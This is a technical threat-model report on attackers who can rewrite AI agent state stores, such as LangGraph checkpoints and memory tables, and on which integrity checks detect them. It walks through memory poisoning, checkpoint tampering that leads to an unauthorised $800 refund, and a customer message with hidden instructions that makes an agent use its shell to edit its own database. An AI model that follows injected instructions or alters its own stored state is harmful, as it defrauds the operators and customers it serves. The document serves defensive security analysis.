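# Threat model for AI agent state stores: what a database-level attacker can rewrite and what integrity checks can detect

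## What an agent state store holds and how a restart uses it

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model a task and a set of tools, such as a search function or a payment service, and then calls the model repeatedly until the task is complete. Most agents record their work outside the running program, in a database or set of files called an agent state store. The store holds the conversation so far, the results of tool calls, the next step, and facts to keep for later conversations. When the program restarts, it reads the store and continues from the state saved there.

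The threat model for state stores assumes an attacker who can read and change the saved data but does not control the agent while it runs. An agent that resumes from altered data may pay the wrong sum or skip an approval. The code that restarts the agent after a crash may not prevent this, because it can load a record without verifying it.

### Why agents save their state

The simplest reason to store an agent's state is crash recovery. Agents work in steps. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026), a study of agents on cloud platforms, defines a step as one call to the model plus the tool calls the model requests. A long task can take dozens of steps, and a program that keeps its progress only in working memory loses all of it when the machine fails. Saving after every step lets the program restart from the last one that succeeded.

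Pauses for human approval are another reason to store an agent's state. An agent that wants to spend money may have to wait for a person, who may not answer until the next morning. Cloud platforms do not keep an idle program running that long by default. Sreenivasa reports that the default idle timeout on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore is 15 minutes. If the agent has shut down by the time the reviewer answers, the store holds the only copy of what the reviewer is approving.

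Agents also save state to remember things across sessions, such as a customer's preferences or a company rule. LangGraph, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, keeps this memory separate from the progress of a single run. According to *Persistence*, a documentation page from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a component called a checkpointer saves the progress of one conversation, and a component called a store saves shared long-term facts ("state store" in this report covers both). Other agents also save permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and audit records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts these as persistent state too, because any of them can authorise what the agent does next.

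### The refund agent

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's refund agent for money back on an order. The agent looks up the order, proposes a refund of $80, waits for a person to approve it and then calls the payment service. This exchange is one thread, meaning one run or conversation under one identifier, here T-17. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's working state at one step, and T-17 has five.

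| Checkpoint | State of the case | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Request received | Look up the order |
| C2 | Order looked up | Propose a refund |
| C3 | Refund of $80 proposed | Ask for approval |
| C4 | Paused for approval | Wait for the reviewer |
| C5 | Approved | Pay $80 |

The agent also has a long-term memory that all its threads share. One row holds the rule that refunds above $200 need human review. The $80 refund is under that limit, and T-17 pauses only because the shop sends every new customer's first refund to a reviewer.

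Suppose the server crashes just after it writes C5, before any money has gone out. When the agent restarts, what it does about T-17 depends on the rows it reads back.

### The checkpoints table, column by column

LangGraph can save to several databases. The simplest is SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one ordinary file. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, a security analysis from the firm Check Point, printed the definition of the SQLite table `checkpoints`, which has seven columns. The row for C5 would look roughly like this:

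| Column | Content in the row for C5 |
|---|---|
| `thread_id` | T-17 |
| `checkpoint_ns` | (empty) |
| `checkpoint_id` | C5 |
| `parent_checkpoint_id` | C4 |
| `type` | msgpack |
| `checkpoint` | Encoded bytes: messages, the $80, the approval, version counters |
| `metadata` | `{"source": "loop", "step": 4}` |

The `thread_id` ties the row to one conversation. The application supplies this identifier on every call, and LangGraph uses it to find everything else.

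The next column, `checkpoint_ns`, is a namespace. LangGraph describes an agent as a graph whose nodes are functions, such as one that looks up orders and one that pays, and a node can contain a smaller graph, called a subgraph. The namespace is empty for checkpoints of the main graph, while for a subgraph's checkpoints it contains the node's name and a unique identifier.

`checkpoint_id` identifies the row and determines its place in chronological order. An example is `1ef663ba-28fe-6528-8002-5a559208592c`. The thread, namespace and `checkpoint_id` together form the table's primary key, so the database rejects a second row with the same three values.

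`parent_checkpoint_id` contains only the identifier of the previous checkpoint, and nothing computed from that checkpoint's content. An empty field normally marks the first checkpoint of a thread, but when LangGraph's PostgreSQL version prunes old checkpoints, it also leaves this field empty in any surviving checkpoint whose parent it deleted.

The `type` column gives the serialisation format of the bytes in the `checkpoint` column. Serialisation converts data in a program's memory into bytes that the program can write to disk and later turn back into the same data. LangGraph usually uses msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON.

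The `checkpoint` column holds the agent's state. It decodes to a small dictionary with a format version, a timestamp, the checkpoint's identifier, the values of the graph's channels, and two sets of version numbers, `channel_versions` and `versions_seen`, which matter on restart. A channel is one named variable of the agent's state, such as the list of messages or the refund amount. The identifier is also stored in its own column. The sample code for reading a row in LangChain's *Checkpointers*, the main documentation for this part of LangGraph, takes the identifier from that column without comparing it with the copy in `checkpoint`.

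The last item, `metadata`, is a set of JSON notes that record whether the checkpoint came from user input, the normal loop or a manual update, and which step it belongs to. Applications can add their own notes, such as a user's name.

A second table, `writes`, holds the output of individual nodes. LangGraph creates a full checkpoint only at the end of a super-step, in which all the nodes due at that point run, possibly in parallel. If one node crashes, the nodes that finished have already saved their results in `writes`, so the restart does not run them again. LangGraph also records pauses in `writes`, under a reserved channel name. A real LangGraph run of the refund agent would record the pause as a row in `writes` attached to a checkpoint. It would also create an extra checkpoint before the first node runs. The five-row version of T-17 omits both details.

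LangGraph keeps old rows. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agent recovery, points out that LangGraph sets no default limit on a thread's history. When a developer corrects the state through LangGraph's update function, it adds a new checkpoint and leaves the original unchanged. After the crash, the file therefore holds C1 to C4 as well as C5, and each is a complete state from which the agent could run.

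### From the newest row to the next action

To restart a run, the application passes LangGraph the identifier T-17 and asks it to resume. The identifier alone is not enough, because LangGraph starts new work on top of the saved state if the application also passes a new message, and replays the run from an older checkpoint if the application passes that checkpoint's identifier. If the latest checkpoint has no unfinished work, resuming returns the saved result, according to LangChain's documentation for the JavaScript version.

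LangGraph then has to find the newest checkpoint. LangChain publishes sample code for developers who write their own storage backend. The query in that code selects all rows with the right thread and namespace and ends with `ORDER BY checkpoint_id DESC LIMIT 1`, which sorts the identifiers as text in descending order and takes the first. *SqliteSaver*, LangChain's reference page for the SQLite version, describes the same ordering for lists of checkpoints and confirms that LangGraph loads the latest checkpoint when the application doesn't specify one. The SQLite listing query in Porat's analysis sorts by the same column.

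This works because the identifiers begin with the time of their creation. LangChain calls them ULIDs, which sort alphabetically by creation time, but the samples in its documentation have the form of version-6 UUIDs, which also sort this way. In one sample history, the second group of characters in each identifier is 28f0, 28f4, 28f9 and 28fe, from the oldest checkpoint to the newest. The checkpoint with the largest identifier is therefore treated as the newest. The timestamp inside the bytes, the step number in `metadata` and the parent pointer are not used to choose it.

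LangGraph then uses the `type` column to pick the matching decoder and runs it on the bytes. Decoding can be dangerous. Porat found that crafted msgpack bytes could run commands on the server, a flaw that LangChain patched in March 2026. LangGraph also fetches the rows in `writes` that belong to the chosen checkpoint.

LangGraph then puts the decoded values back into the channels, which restores the message history. The standard SQLite layout stores the entire history in a single row. A newer option, `DeltaChannel`, still in beta, stores only the changes at each step, so that a long conversation does not fill the database with near-identical copies. With that option, LangGraph rebuilds the history by following the parent pointers back through earlier checkpoints and replaying their writes. LangChain warns developers that if the lookup of a parent finds nothing, the channel comes back empty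 without an error.

LangGraph then works out which node to run next from the two sets of version numbers, since no column of the table stores the answer. Each channel has a version that changes whenever a node writes to it, and `versions_seen` records the channel versions each node last processed. A node is due to run when a channel that triggers it has a newer version than the one recorded for that node. In C5, the approval has just arrived and the payment node has not yet processed it, so the payment node runs. It reads $80 from the restored state and calls the payment service.

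If the next node had been a call to the model, LangGraph would have sent the restored conversation with it. A model does not retain its earlier replies between calls. In Sreenivasa's deployment of customer-service agents, every step sent the whole conversation so far, about 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model returned a median of about 100. The model in such an agent has only the store's version of the conversation to work from.

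The newest row can also lag behind real events. In the Python version of LangGraph, a developer can choose to save only when a run exits, in the background while the next step runs, or before the next step starts. Even with the last and strictest option, if the server crashes after the payment goes through but before LangGraph writes the next checkpoint, C5 is still the newest row and a restart runs the payment node again. C5 is a genuine and current record of what LangGraph saved, but it doesn't show that the customer has already paid. Developers usually handle this in the payment service, which can recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

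### Other layouts

LangChain recommends PostgreSQL, a database that runs as a server, for production use. There, LangGraph splits the data over three tables. LangChain's *PostgresSaver* describes a `checkpoints` table with one row per checkpoint, a `checkpoint_blobs` table with channel values filed by channel and version, and a `checkpoint_writes` table with the outputs of single nodes. On loading, LangGraph reads the version numbers in the checkpoint row and fetches the matching values. If the message list did not change between C4 and C5, they can both point to the same stored value, which saves space. One logical checkpoint is therefore spread over several rows, and a single row can belong to several checkpoints. Operations that touch many rows need a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect all together or not at all. For example, LangGraph deletes the complete history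 of a set of threads by removing their checkpoints, writes and values in one transaction.

According to LangChain's *MIGRATIONS*, the code that sets up the PostgreSQL table for long-term memory, each row has a `prefix` (a kind of folder), a `key`, a JSON `value`, creation and last-update times, and an optional expiry date, but no thread or parent. The refund rule might have the prefix `policies` and the key `refund_limit`. The prefix and key together identify the row, so a new version of the rule replaces the old one, and the table has no history like that of T-17.

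An agent can fetch such a row by its key or search for it by meaning. To make search possible, the software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. LangChain's *base* module shows a setup with 1,536 numbers per text. The database compares the query's embedding with the stored ones and returns the nearest items. A searchable memory item therefore contains both the numbers that determine whether a search finds it and the text that the model then reads.

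Coding agents, which edit software on a developer's machine, often don't use a database. They commonly append each message and tool result to a plain text file, one JSON record per line, and resume by reading the file back. The last line is the newest entry, and any program that runs under the developer's account can usually open the file. Many coding agents also save the project's files. Wu and colleagues describe how Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, copies these files into a separate hidden Git repository after it changes files or runs commands. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, stores file snapshots in a similar repository and by default keeps at most 20 per project.

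The most extensive systems save the entire machine. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud environments, takes snapshots of the file system and the machine's memory together, including running programs. The single SQLite table is the easiest of these designs to inspect by eye, so it is a good one for tracing how a change in stored data affects an agent's next action.

### Terms for checking stored data

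LangGraph can encrypt what it saves if a developer turns that on, but none of the seven columns of `checkpoints` is reserved for evidence that the row is intact, such as a checksum, hash or digital signature. A checksum is a short number computed from data to reveal accidental damage, such as a bit that flipped on a failing disk. A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the data, designed so that finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A secret key is a long random value that only authorised programs or people hold, so outsiders cannot reproduce a computation that depends on it. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from data and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

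## The attacker who can write to stored data

How useful an integrity check is depends on what might have changed the data. A checksum detects a bit flipped by a failing disk, but someone with the database password can change a row and update its checksum to match.

### What the attacker has and lacks

An at-rest attacker can read and write an agent's stored data but does not control the agent's running process or hold its secret keys. Data "at rest" is data on a disk or in a database, as opposed to data in a running program's memory.

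This attacker can read any row and keep a copy. They can update a row, for example by changing the $80 in C5 to $800. They can insert a row, such as a sixth checkpoint for T-17, or delete one, such as the refund rule. They can also restore a row or the whole database, replacing the current version with an earlier copy. It is safest to assume that they know the format too, since LangGraph's code is public. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), a study of defences for agent memory, likewise assumes that attackers know the agent's architecture and how it searches its memory, and lack only the secret key.

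Encryption makes reading and precise editing harder, but an attacker can still delete encrypted rows or put old ones back. If the database does the encrypting, it also decrypts the rows for anyone who logs in with a valid password, including an attacker who stole it.

The attacker has no access to the agent's process, so they cannot change the agent's code, call its tools or alter a value it has already loaded. An edit to C5 takes effect only when the agent next reads C5. The wait is often short, because LangGraph rereads the thread's latest checkpoint whenever the customer sends a new message.

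The attacker also lacks any secret key that the agent keeps outside the store, an assumption that depends on how the developer stores the key. Sharma recommends keeping it in a secrets manager (a service that releases keys only to approved programs) or a dedicated hardware device, and never in application code. If a developer saves the key in the same database or backup as the checkpoints, anyone who can read the store also has the key. Similarly, an intruder who can write to the folder where the agent's code is stored can replace that code, and is then no longer an at-rest attacker.

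### Routes to the store

The simplest way to gain write access is with a stolen password. LangGraph's maintainers list leaked credentials, a compromised database and abuse of an administrative data path as ways to gain this access in the security advisory *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (GitHub, 2026). The password for the agent's own database account gives an intruder nearly all the access they need, because LangGraph needs that account to add checkpoints, replace memory rows and delete old threads.

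An attacker can also get in through a flaw in the code that queries the store. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and part of that text runs as a command. Porat found such a flaw in the SQLite version of LangGraph's checkpointer. An application could let users filter a thread's history by a metadata field, such as a user name. LangGraph handled the filter's value safely but pasted the field's name directly into the query. A quotation mark in the name could therefore end the quoted text early and let an attacker add a `UNION SELECT`, which appends rows to the results. LangGraph then decoded the appended row as if it had come from the `checkpoints` table.

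That row existed only in the result of one query, and the database file did not change. A nightly check of the whole file would have found nothing wrong, but a check on each row as LangGraph loads it could have caught the forgery. The flaw affected self-hosted LangGraph applications that used the SQLite or Redis checkpointer and let users control the history filter. LangChain fixed the SQLite version in December 2025 and the Redis version in February 2026.

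An attacker can also gain write access through shared storage. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in LangGraph's cache, a separate store for results that the agent may need again. To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to write to the cache. They could do so through a Redis server that has weak authentication and is reachable by other customers of the same infrastructure, or through a shared volume, which is disk space that several machines or containers can write to. A checkpoint file on the same volume would be just as exposed.

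An attacker who can read backups can get old copies of the data to restore. An attacker who can write to backups can alter the data there and wait for an administrator to copy it into the live database when recovering from an unrelated failure.

Some attackers can write to the database without breaking in. The *memorywire* paper (Munirathinam, 2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, warns that anyone with write access to the database file can rewrite its history, perhaps to hide an earlier deletion or to fabricate a record that frames an operator. A database administrator at the online shop, for example, could have full access to the tables but none to the payment service.

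### A ladder of powers

These routes give attackers different amounts of power, so a check that stops one attacker may fail against another. The list below orders the routes by what a check would have to withstand.

| Rung | Power over the store | Example in the refund agent's store |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Random damage, with no aim | A failing disk flips a bit in C5 |
| Inserter | Adds rows, but cannot change or delete existing ones | Adds a sixth checkpoint to T-17 |
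| Editor | Reads, changes, adds or deletes any row or byte, without the secret key | Changes $80 to $800 in C5 |
| Restorer | Has the editor's powers and older copies of the data | Puts back an old refund rule with a $500 limit |
| Key holder | Has the restorer's powers and the secret key, or controls the program that writes | Writes a false C5 that passes every check based on the key |

The restorer is the strongest at-rest attacker. The inserter and the editor are weaker at-rest attackers, and the key holder falls outside the definition.

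An old copy helps an attacker only if the store contains something the attacker cannot recompute. Otherwise, an editor who wants the $500 limit back can type it in. Suppose every row carries a keyed tag, a short value computed from the data and a secret key. Without the key, the editor cannot make a valid tag for a changed rule, but the restorer can put back the old row with its old tag, which is still valid. The two attackers differ less for checkpoints. C4 is still in the table, so an editor can return T-17 to its state at C4 by deleting C5 and its associated writes, without having saved a copy.

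Sharma's "unsigned adversary" is an inserter, which can add entries to an agent's memory without any credential but cannot modify or delete existing ones. Sharma suggests it could get in through a misconfigured database, SQL injection or a stolen backup with append rights, though a real intruder using either of the first two could often do more than insert. By adding one row with a larger identifier than C5, an inserter can change which state T-17 resumes from. It cannot overwrite the refund rule, but it can add a false rule under another key for the agent to find by search. Sharma cites an earlier attack, AgentPoison, in which one planted entry in a database of 23,000 achieved a 62% success rate.

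Whether an intruder can edit stored records or only insert new ones can depend on where the restriction is enforced. The memorywire software only adds rows to its audit log, and Munirathinam reports that its code contains no command to change or delete them. But SQLite does not enforce this rule, so anyone who opens the file with another program can delete the whole log.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for collections of documents that agents consult, defines four adversaries. The "silent content tamperer" falsifies a document's text, the "history rewriter" its author and date, and the "checkpoint forger" the log that records the state of the whole collection. All three are editors, with read and write access to the records they attack. ContextNest's defence is a hash chain, a sequence of records in which each contains a hash that depends on the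 record before it. Computing these hashes takes no secret key, so an editor could recompute them after a change, and Sulpovar and colleagues do not discuss this in their threat model. The fourth adversary, the "stale-version inducer", cannot write to the collection. It interferes with delivery, for example through a misconfigured cache, so that the agent reads an outdated document. It has no place on the ladder, although a restorer could give the agent the same outdated text.

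*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a restorer with some extra powers. This adversary controls the machine around the agent. It can read and change unencrypted state, and it can delete protected copies or return them to an earlier version, though it cannot alter them unnoticed. It can also crash the agent at any moment and run a malicious tool server. It cannot reach the agent's live memory, because the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, which hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On an ordinary server without that isolation, someone with full control of the machine can usually read the process's memory and take the key, which would make them a key holder.

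### Attackers who go through the agent

Many published attacks on agent memory need no access to the store. The attacker talks to the agent, or leaves text where the agent will read it, and the agent saves something false through its ordinary code. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups attacks by the access they require. AgentPoison requires writing to the collection the agent searches. MINJA works through queries alone, and eTAMP requires only that the agent visit a web page the attacker has manipulated.

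An attacker can plant the same false memory by writing directly to the storage backend or by working through dialogue. MemMorph, an attack that biases an agent's choice of tools, has a setting for each route. Once the agent retrieves the memory, the route may not affect what it does next.

Whether an integrity check can detect a false entry depends on how the entry got into the store. Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that the manager has raised the limit to $1,000, and the agent believes this and saves it as a rule. The authorised program wrote that row in the usual place and would have given it a valid tag. The row's integrity is intact, because integrity means only that the data is exactly what an authorised writer wrote. Sharma therefore defines a separate "authenticated adversary", a legitimate user who can plant a limited number of entries through normal conversation. Munirathinam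 places this attack outside what memorywire can prevent. If someone fools an agent into storing "Alice is in the building", the software will store and return exactly that. Jin and colleagues call such attacks in-band and direct tampering with the store out-of-band.

An attacker who compromises the agent itself controls what its process does, perhaps by running code inside it, and can use the agent's own permission to write. LangGraph's update function would save this attacker's false checkpoint like any other, and a tagging component would tag it, so the attacker is in effect a key holder even if they never see the key.

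### An agent that can open its own database

The boundary is harder to draw when an agent has a shell, a tool that runs commands on its machine. Suppose the refund agent has a shell that can write to its SQLite file. A customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them by running a command that changes $80 to $800 in the `checkpoints` table. The agent made this change, but the command bypassed LangGraph's checkpointer and any code there that computes tags.

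The attacker's classification depends less on who started the write than on whether the writer could have produced the evidence that the check looks for. If the shell runs in a separate container that shares the database file but not the key, the attacker is an editor, or a restorer if the shell made copies earlier. A keyed tag would expose the changed row. If the shell runs under the agent's own user account, it can often read the key from a configuration file or from the process's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. The attacker is then a key holder, and a valid tag doesn't show that the row is genuine. The same model with the same tool can fall on either side of the boundary, depending on how the developer set up the shell.

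OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, treats anyone who can modify its local state as effectively a trusted operator, according to a mirrored copy of its security policy. The policy also puts reports of flaws that require write access to the agent's memory files out of scope. But *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, records that the project issued an advisory when a compromised model could save unsafe changes to its own configuration. So the project does not count the model as an operator, even though a model with an unrestricted shell may have the write access that defines an operator under the policy.

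### The "already compromised" objection

In their GitHub advisory on the msgpack flaw, LangGraph's maintainers argue that in most deployments the ability to modify stored checkpoints "already implies a serious incident", an objection that applies to this whole threat model. They class the flaw as a post-exploitation issue, which matters only once an attacker has got in, and they had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The OSV entry for a later LangGraph flaw repeats the argument, and INCIBE likewise calls the cache flaw a post-compromise escalation. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation of the msgpack flaw and judged that attackers could not automate an attack, according to MITRE's official record of the flaw (2026).

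Someone who can rewrite the shop's database can already read customers' messages and destroy every open case, so the shop has to close that breach whatever the agent does next. Tighter access to the database would also stop the attacker sooner than a check on each row would.

Someone who can edit the store often has different privileges from the agent. The shop's database administrator can change every row but cannot send money, while the refund agent can. If the administrator changes $80 to $800 in C5, the agent resumes and pays $800, which the administrator could not have done directly. Jin and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that Patlan and colleagues demonstrated on the agent framework ElizaOS. Tampering with its externally stored conversation history led to unauthorised financial actions.

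LangGraph's maintainers accept part of this reply. They say the added risk is that an attacker with write access could run code in the agent's process, where there may be cloud credentials, and they advise developers to treat checkpoint stores as integrity-sensitive. CISA rated the flaw's technical impact as total. The maintainers offer an optional strict mode, which limits the types of object LangGraph will rebuild from a checkpoint. Strict mode doesn't block the altered refund, because $800 and $80 are the same type of value.

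Porat's injection attack also casts doubt on the premise that a breach must come first. The maintainers state that an attacker must be able to modify stored checkpoint bytes or compromise a trusted component that writes them. Porat's attacker needed neither, because a user could supply the malicious bytes inside a query if the application exposed the history filter. The maintainers also wrote that they knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. That is reasonable for an up-to-date installation, because LangChain had released fixes for both injection flaws by the time they published the statement on 5 March 2026. But a server that still ran the old versions and exposed the filter remained open to the attack.

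The objection holds where one account controls everything. On a developer's laptop, a coding agent's transcripts, program files and credentials usually belong to the same user. An intruder with that account can use the credentials directly and does not need to forge a memory. OpenClaw's policy makes sense in this setting. Integrity checks would still detect accidental changes, but they offer little protection from someone who can replace the program that runs them.

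The reply is right when privileges are split, such as when a database server has its own administrators or several services share one database. A developer can check for this by listing everyone who can write to the store and asking whether the agent can do anything that at least one of them cannot. For the refund agent, the payment call is enough reason to protect the store.

Even a company that accepts the objection has to recover from the incident. Suppose the shop discovers that its password was stolen and changes it, as the maintainers advise. This locks the intruder out, but the altered rows are still in the database, and T-17 will resume from them the next time it runs. Staff have to work out which rows the intruder changed. If the store contains no integrity evidence, they can do so only by comparing it with logs or a copy that the intruder could not reach.

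## Recoverability and integrity

LangGraph can restart T-17 from an altered C5, because it needs only a row that it can find, decode and run from. A recoverable store can therefore still lack three other properties that matter when an agent acts on saved data.

### Four properties

| Property | What it requires | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability | A run can continue from saved state after a failure | An upgrade removes the decoder for C5's format. The row is genuine and current, but T-17 cannot restart. |
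| Internal consistency | The parts of the stored data agree with each other and with the format's rules | A bug makes the agent save a refund of $80 beside a message that proposes $60. The agent did write these bytes, and T-17 can restart. |
| Integrity | The data is exactly what an authorised writer wrote, in the place where they wrote it | An intruder changes $80 to $800 everywhere in C5. The row is consistent, and T-17 can restart. |
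| Freshness | The data is the latest authorised version | An intruder puts back the old refund rule with its $500 limit. The shop's own software wrote that row, but the rule is out of date. |

Integrity covers where a row is stored as well as what it contains. If an intruder copies C5 into another customer's thread, every byte of the approval is genuine, but no authorised program wrote it there. Freshness depends on integrity, because a forged row was never an authorised version, current or old. Recoverability requires only that the row be consistent enough for the software to decode it and work out the next node.

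Ding and colleagues use "recoverability" differently, to describe whether an operator can roll back a stored item's consequences, including the data the agent derived from it and the decisions it affected.

Suppose the server crashes after an intruder has changed C5 to $800. The agent restarts and pays $800. If it crashes again before paying, it still pays $800 after the next restart. The agent would pass a test that measured only whether it recovers from crashes.

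Suppose the shop saves space by keeping only the newest checkpoint of each thread, and gives each one a keyed tag. The intruder changes C5, the tag no longer matches, and the agent refuses to load the row. The shop avoids a false payment, but because T-17 has no other checkpoint, it cannot continue until staff rebuild the case from the order records. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop could stop every thread by changing one byte in each row. Keeping C4 would give staff a checkpoint to restore, though they would first have to decide whether it was safe.

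### What restart guarantees cover

Atomic commit is one of several database mechanisms that make restarts reliable. It keeps a transaction all-or-nothing even in a crash. By default, SQLite does this with a rollback journal, a temporary file containing the original content of the pages that a transaction changes. A page is a fixed-size block of the database file, normally 4,096 bytes. According to SQLite's documentation, deleting the journal commits the transaction. If the server crashes before that, SQLite copies the original content back. After a restart, the refund agent therefore finds either all of C5 or none of it.

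With a write-ahead log, SQLite appends new content to a separate file and later copies it into the main file. After a crash, SQLite can recover committed changes from the log. Developers can also keep the rollback journal only in memory or turn it off, but according to SQLite's documentation, a crash during a transaction will then very likely corrupt the database.

Recovery can itself leave the store out of date. avi.im's *PSA*, a blog post about corruption in SQLite, notes that entries in the write-ahead log have checksums. When SQLite finds a damaged entry, it ignores that entry and all later ones without raising an error. If the damaged entry contained C5 and SQLite had not yet copied it into the main file, T-17 would resume from C4. The outdated database would still open normally and pass a consistency check.

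Schema constraints are rules that the database applies to every write, such as the primary key of the `checkpoints` table. A rule on a numeric column could reject "eighty" but would accept both 80 and 800. A rule could also cap refunds at a fixed sum, but LangGraph stores the amount inside encoded bytes, which ordinary column rules do not interpret.

### Testing how frameworks resume

Agent frameworks need further rules about what happens on a restart. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, proposed a "resume contract" with six main rules:

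- Execution continues from the last recorded state.
- Each external effect, such as a payment, happens at most once, unless someone deliberately starts a second branch of the run.
- If someone deliberately answers the same pause in two ways, each branch follows its own answer.
- The framework rejects state that violates the schema instead of saving it.
- Only one resume can use a given approval.
- Two restarts from identical saved data make the same decision about which steps to repeat.

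A framework that blocked every attempt to resume a run would satisfy all six rules, so Khan also requires that runs eventually finish. Khan used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, to confirm that one design could satisfy all the rules together.

Khan then tested five frameworks, in versions available in July 2026. Most tests used fixed Python functions instead of a language model, so that the results did not depend on a model's output. The tests interrupted or killed the program at chosen points and counted the external effects separately from the framework's own state.

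| Framework | A main finding |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Repeated completed work after a crash, and saved invalid state without an error |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Repeated the code before one kind of pause, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI | Repeated a completed method after restoring a checkpoint, although its documentation rules this out |
| pydantic-graph | Could not load its own saved file after a crash inside a step |
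| AutoGen AgentChat | Rejected altered state with an error when loading it |

Khan killed the process just after LangGraph had saved a finished task's result in the `writes` table. On restart, LangGraph ran the task again, which contradicts its documentation on the table, which is meant to prevent such repeats. The saved results did prevent a repeat when a parallel task failed with an ordinary error and the process kept running.

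Simultaneous restarts were a more serious problem for any agent that handles money. When two processes resumed the same paused run at the same time, both executed the step that required approval in ten out of ten trials, on SQLite and on PostgreSQL. When 16 processes started at once, one approval produced 16 effects. For the refund agent, that could mean 16 payments of $80 unless the payment service recognised the duplicates. After the two-process test, the saved state recorded only one branch.

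CrewAI's saved state also hid a repeated method call. In one test where nobody had tampered with the data, the final counter was 11, the correct value, but the separate record showed that the completed method had run twice. If that method had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice.

To test validation, Khan declared a list of text strings and had a node add an empty value. LangGraph saved the invalid list without raising an error. If this was the run's last write, LangGraph's function for reading state returned the bad value as normal. Khan built an add-on that validates state before LangGraph saves it. With the add-on, the same write raised an error and left the last valid checkpoint in place.

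The pydantic-graph store duplicated no effects after the crash because it failed to resume and nothing ran. AutoGen's result looks closest to an integrity check, but AutoGen leaves the application to store its state, and Khan scored the test as validation against a schema. The result doesn't establish that AutoGen would reject an altered amount that fits the schema, such as $800.

Khan repeated the tests on several machines, but no independent team has reproduced them. The tests check for correct resumption after a process stops. They do not cover hostile edits, and the contract does not model an attacker. For work on attacks, Khan cites ACRFence, which studies how attackers can use checkpoint restoration to repeat an action or revive an old authority.

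A framework that satisfied the whole contract would still pay the forged $800. It would continue from the recorded state, accept 800 as a valid number and make the payment exactly once. Requiring identical data to lead to identical decisions even increases the attacker's influence, because the saved data alone then determines which steps the agent runs after a restart.

### Whether a saved state is still fit to use

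A genuine checkpoint can also be unsafe to resume from. Suppose the reviewer withdraws the approval an hour after the agent saves C5, and the agent has not yet recorded the withdrawal. C5 is intact and is the newest row, but the agent should not resume from it and make the payment.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, argue for defining a recoverable system as one that either selects a saved state and a next action that current evidence and rules support, or declines to continue automatically. They distinguish the newest stored checkpoint from the newest eligible one.

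In one experiment, a program saved an approved document, A, and then a model's rewrite, B, which broke a requirement. A simulated tool failure then forced the program to restore one of them. Over 20 paired trials, the program always restored B when its policy was to use the newest checkpoint, and always restored A when its policy was to consult eligibility records. It confirmed with a hash that each restored file was an exact copy. A model then repaired the file, and all 40 final documents met the requirement. Neither the hash nor the final document showed that half the repairs had started from a rejected version.

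Zhang and Liu designed these trials so that the newest checkpoint would be the wrong one. The results show that such an error can go unnoticed, but they don't measure how often it happens.

Another experiment tested whether a program would stop when it should. In some cases, the evidence for every checkpoint had expired. In others, a checkpoint was still sound but the outcome of an external action was unknown, as when the refund agent crashes between paying and saving. The program stopped in all 24 runs where the rules required it to stop and continued in all 12 where they required it to continue.

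This judgement relies on evidence that an attacker may also be able to change. If the shop keeps its eligibility records in the same database as its checkpoints, an attacker who can edit that database can forge C5 and mark it eligible. The threat model for Zhang and Liu's permission tests excludes later tampering with retained records.

In a test of a related weakness, an attacker replaced the client program and widened the policy's list of permitted actions. The verifier accepted the run when it took its copy of the policy from that client. When the calling program had kept its own copy from before the client existed, the verifier rejected the run, but the action had already taken place.

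### SQLite's checks

SQLite describes its `integrity_check` command as a low-level check of formatting and consistency. It reports problems within the database, such as duplicate values in a column that must be unique, or a section of the file that two tables both use. It also compares each index, a sorted structure that speeds up searches, with its table. If it finds nothing wrong, it returns "ok".

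A faster version, `quick_check`, doesn't test uniqueness or index content. Neither command tests foreign keys, which require a value in one row to match a row elsewhere. SQLite has a separate command for those.

These commands can find structural damage from a faulty disk or an interrupted write, but they can miss a wrong value in a sound structure. In a test described on avi.im, flipping one bit in a small bank database file changed an account balance from $83,000 to zero, and `integrity_check` still passed. According to SQLite's documentation, which the post quotes, the hardware and operating system are responsible for detecting such errors.

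An ordinary SQL `UPDATE` leaves even fewer inconsistencies for `integrity_check` to detect, because SQLite changes the row and any affected index entries together. A C5 containing $800 is therefore as well formed as the original.

SQLite's *The Checksum VFS Shim* describes an optional extension that adds an 8-byte checksum to the end of every page when it writes the page, and verifies the checksum at each read. If the checksum doesn't match the page, SQLite returns an error instead of the data. The extension would probably have caught the change to Alice's balance, because its purpose is to detect random bit flips on a storage device.

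New SQLite databases don't have these checksums until a developer loads the extension and reserves exactly 8 bytes at the end of each page, which rules out other extensions that need the same space. If an intruder runs an `UPDATE` through a program that has loaded the extension, the extension computes a correct checksum for the changed page. An `UPDATE` from a program without the extension could leave an outdated checksum, and the next verified read would fail. But the extension is public and uses no secret key, so an intruder can load it too.

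### PostgreSQL's checks

PostgreSQL's built-in checksums, described in *Data Checksums*, cover only data pages, not temporary files or internal data structures. The server updates a page's checksum when it writes the page and verifies it each time it reads the page.

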